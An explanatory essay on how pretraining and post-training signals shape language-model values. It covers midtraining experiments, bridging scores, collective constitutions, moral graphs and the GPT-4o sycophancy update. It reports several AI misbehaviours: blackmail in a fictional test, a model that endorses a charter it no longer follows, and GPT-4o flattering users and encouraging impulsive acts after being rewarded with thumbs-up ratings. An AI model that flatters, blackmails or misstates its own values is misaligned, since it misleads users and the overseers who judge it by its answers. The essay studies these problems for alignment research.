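*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' stances on 11 topics through post-training. Fine-tuning on example answers changed the stances quickly. When a small Llama 3 model was trained on real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. The same model became more supportive of immigration when trained on the Alpaca dataset instead.

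Bhatia and colleagues found that further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers changed the model's values little, because both answers in a pair usually expressed the same values. Raters can't teach a model a value by choosing between answers that express it equally. The study didn't vary the pretraining text, so its results don't show how much that text matters.

Two other experiments added values before post-training and then tried to remove them. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a model trained on 3,000 documents about compassion for animals. The model scored 60% on a test of that value. It scored 36% after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, and 65% after fine-tuning on 5,000 coding examples instead. The test had only 30 questions in English, but the gap between the two fine-tuned models also appeared in other languages.

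Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading voyages to crews. In midtraining, the stage between general pretraining and post-training that uses chosen documents, they trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter for choosing crews fairly. They then fine-tuned it on examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 2% of the fine-tuning examples to favor the lowest price reduced this to 13%.

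The model still endorsed the charter when asked about it. A developer who only interviewed the model would have missed the change.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, repeated part of the experiment by Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of its o4-mini. After training in math, coding and reasoning, the good and bad examples still affected the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. They had no consistent effect in realistic chats, and no effect on average in tasks where the model acted on its own. OpenAI left out safety training, so the result doesn't show how the examples would combine with it.

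Anthropic had more success with documents about the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave, combined with stories about AI characters who act well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that training on both reduced a model's rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefits of such documents persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

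In one series of fine-tuning experiments, training on examples of good conduct alone lowered misaligned behavior from 22% to 15%, while training on examples that also included ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%. Anthropic has also reported that training on documents about a model's intended values before fine-tuning worked better than fine-tuning alone at every amount of data it tested.

In Anthropic's experiment, later training pushed in the same direction as the documents, while in the one by Baines and colleagues it pushed against them. This may explain much of the difference in results. The effects of unrelated training are harder to predict. Training on coding preserved compassion for animals, but reasoning training mostly erased the effect in OpenAI's test. Post-training can also teach broad values by itself. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial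 models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behavior on dozens of tests, including in areas not used for training.

A better pretraining corpus helps, but a poor signal in post-training can undo its benefits, so developers need a signal of considered values at both stages.

### Asking people what they want

The simplest alternative to using clicks is to ask people what they value. In the Twitter audit, ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced anger in the feed. A developer could ask readers whether they were glad to have read a page, and train a classifier to predict their answers.

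Having people rate pages to train a filter would be affordable. Llama rated 460,000 pages to train FineWeb-Edu's filter. If one person read each page for three minutes at $15 an hour, the same number of ratings would cost about $345,000. The classifier could still learn the style of pages people like, as educational filters seem to do with educational pages.

Companies have also surveyed people about how a chatbot should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should act. The respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. Such surveys affect post-training rather than the corpus.

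An average of survey answers can hide disagreement between groups. If 60% of readers approve of an article, it might have moderate support in both political parties, or one party might love it and the other hate it.

### Bridging

Bridging deals with such splits by rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree. X uses it in Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections and context to posts. Contributors rate one another's notes as helpful or unhelpful, and the program predicts each rating as

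rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generous the rater is. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ, so their product is high when the two match. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for viewpoint. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if iₙ is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or lower.

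The program infers people's viewpoints from their votes, without labels for who is liberal or conservative. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that it does this by finding the difference between people that best accounts for how they vote.

Suppose 80% of raters are on the left (f = −1) and 20% on the right (f = 1), all are equally generous, and μ is 0.3. Everyone on the left finds note A helpful, but only 10% of those on the right do. Three-quarters of the raters on each side find note B helpful.

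| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average approval | 82% | 75% |
| Approval from the less favorable side | 10% | 75% |
| Viewpoint, fₙ | −0.45 | 0 |
| Helpfulness, iₙ | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Note A has the higher average approval, but only note B qualifies under bridging, and more raters from the left wouldn't help note A. The real program also penalizes large values, more heavily for helpfulness than for viewpoint, so it attributes approval to shared views where it can. The second row is a simpler form of bridging, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a paper on Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, calls max-min agreement.

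A developer could have people with different views rate a sample of pages and use the bridging scores to train a filter. The filter would probably lower the rank of posts that insult the other side, which engagement ranking promoted in the Twitter audit. It would be less effective against headlines that withhold the news, since both sides may click on them and even enjoy them.

Agreement across a divide doesn't make a judgment considered, because two opposed groups can share a hasty reaction. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) also points out that X's program measures disagreement along a single axis. If the program has learned to separate left from right, it could miss a disagreement between old and young. Raters can also coordinate to manipulate the result, and *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists safeguards that X has added, including a search for groups of raters who vote together.

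Bridging also reduces coverage. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the method under the feature's original name, reports that most notes were highly polarized. The method's designers preferred leaving out good notes to showing bad ones. A corpus filter this strict would remove most writing about politics.

### Collective constitutions

In constitutional AI, a developer writes down principles and trains the model to follow them, which reduces the need for people to rate individual answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) had the public supply the principles. They recruited 1,002 American adults, who proposed 1,127 statements such as "The AI should never sexually harass users" and cast 38,252 votes on them.

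After removing duplicates and unusable statements, the researchers had 275 left. They sorted participants into two opinion groups based on their votes and gave each statement a score:

(chance that a member of group A agrees) × (chance that a member of group B agrees)

The final constitution used statements that scored at least 0.723. A statement with equal approval in both groups needed about 85% in each. A statement with 99% approval in group A and 60% in group B would score 0.59 and fail, even if group A were much larger.

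Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, and the two did equally well in language and math. On contentious topics, the public's model tended to reframe the matter positively rather than refuse to answer.

The participants were representative by age, gender, income and region, except that the researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. The average participant cast fewer than 40 votes on short statements and didn't discuss them with anyone. Voting this way takes more deliberation than liking a post but much less than spending two evenings on the town's traffic.

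*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a form of majority rule. Multiplying the groups' approval rates protects a minority that votes as a group, but not one scattered across both groups. If 5% of each group depends on screen readers and everyone else rejects their proposal, the proposal scores close to zero.

### Moral graphs

Votes show which statements people accept, but not which they would still accept after hearing a better one. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes collecting this information directly. Participants describe what they think matters in a situation, and each description becomes a "values card". The process then records when people consider one card wiser than another for the same situation, and these comparisons form a moral graph.

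For example, someone might ask a chatbot whether to quit a job before finding another. On one card, a good answer might encourage the person to be brave, and on another, it might help them work out how long their savings would last. If participants who chose the first card come to see the second as wiser, the graph gets an arrow from the first to the second. A developer could then favor answers that fit the cards with the most incoming arrows.

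This comes closer to considered values than a like or a survey answer does, because it records which way people's views shift when they think further. It is slower than voting, and a new situation may need new comparisons. The graph doesn't change a model on its own, so the developer still has to turn it into training examples or rules for rating answers.

### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

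Even if a developer removed all influence of engagement from the corpus, user ratings could bring it back. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, usually right after reading it. When a company uses these ratings as a reward in reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for pleasing users, much as a writer is rewarded with likes for pleasing readers.

OpenAI did this in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which it released on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

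The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward. OpenAI believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer wins on the main reward alone, but the flattering one wins if the two scores are added.

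| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training switches from favoring honesty to favoring flattery somewhere between a weight of 30% and 40%. A developer who raised the weight gradually might see no problem before reaching that range.

Before the release, OpenAI had a small group of users try the new model and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. The new reward encouraged much the same reactions, so good results were to be expected. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it. It has since called this "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about behavior block a release even when user tests look good.

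OpenAI released several changes together and called its explanation an early assessment, so the case doesn't prove that thumbs-up data caused the problem. The company also considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky, according to *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*. One compromise would be to use thumbs-down ratings to find faults and leave thumbs-up ratings out of the reward, though users may also give a thumbs-down to an unwelcome truth.

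### Who decides, and what gets lost

Each of these methods requires someone to choose the participants, the questions and the scoring rule, and to decide when people have reflected enough. The values in the experiment by Seawell and colleagues illustrate the difficulty. Many people would endorse compassion for animals on reflection but disagree about whether it rules out eating them. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) acknowledges that the same technique can instill undesirable values, and calls for developers to disclose such training and involve many parties in choosing the values.

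Publishing the values lets outsiders object to them. An article in Lawfare calls Anthropic's constitution aggressively "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). A secret mixture of filters and ratings also favors some values over others, but nobody could criticize it so specifically.

A second objection is that it's paternalistic to give people what they ought to want. OpenAI concedes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default can suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. The objection is weaker if considered values set only the default and users can still ask for gossip or a lurid headline. It is also weaker when users choose the restriction themselves. The party guest could ask the host in advance to take away the potato chips, and a chatbot user could ask for honest criticism before sharing a poem.

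The third objection, that candid or unpopular writing would disappear, is the most serious for a corpus. One page that Maini and colleagues rewrote describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and states that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The new version opens with a gentle conversation between a parent and a child that leaves out the town, the year and the souvenirs, and adds trees that weren't in the original. A model trained only on the rewrite would learn that lynching was wrong but could miss how openly people celebrated it.

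Deleting offensive text may not make a model safer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering training data can durably remove dangerous scientific knowledge from a model, but filtering doesn't seem to prevent toxic answers or compliance with harmful requests. This is another reason to keep the original page alongside the rewrite.

Unpopular opinions need similar protection from bridging. In the United States of 1850, a call to abolish slavery would have scored badly because most white Southerners would have rejected it and enslaved people would have had no vote. Such a text could stay in the corpus if a developer used bridging scores only to choose a chatbot's default tone, but if the developer used them to decide which pages to delete, the model might never be trained on it.
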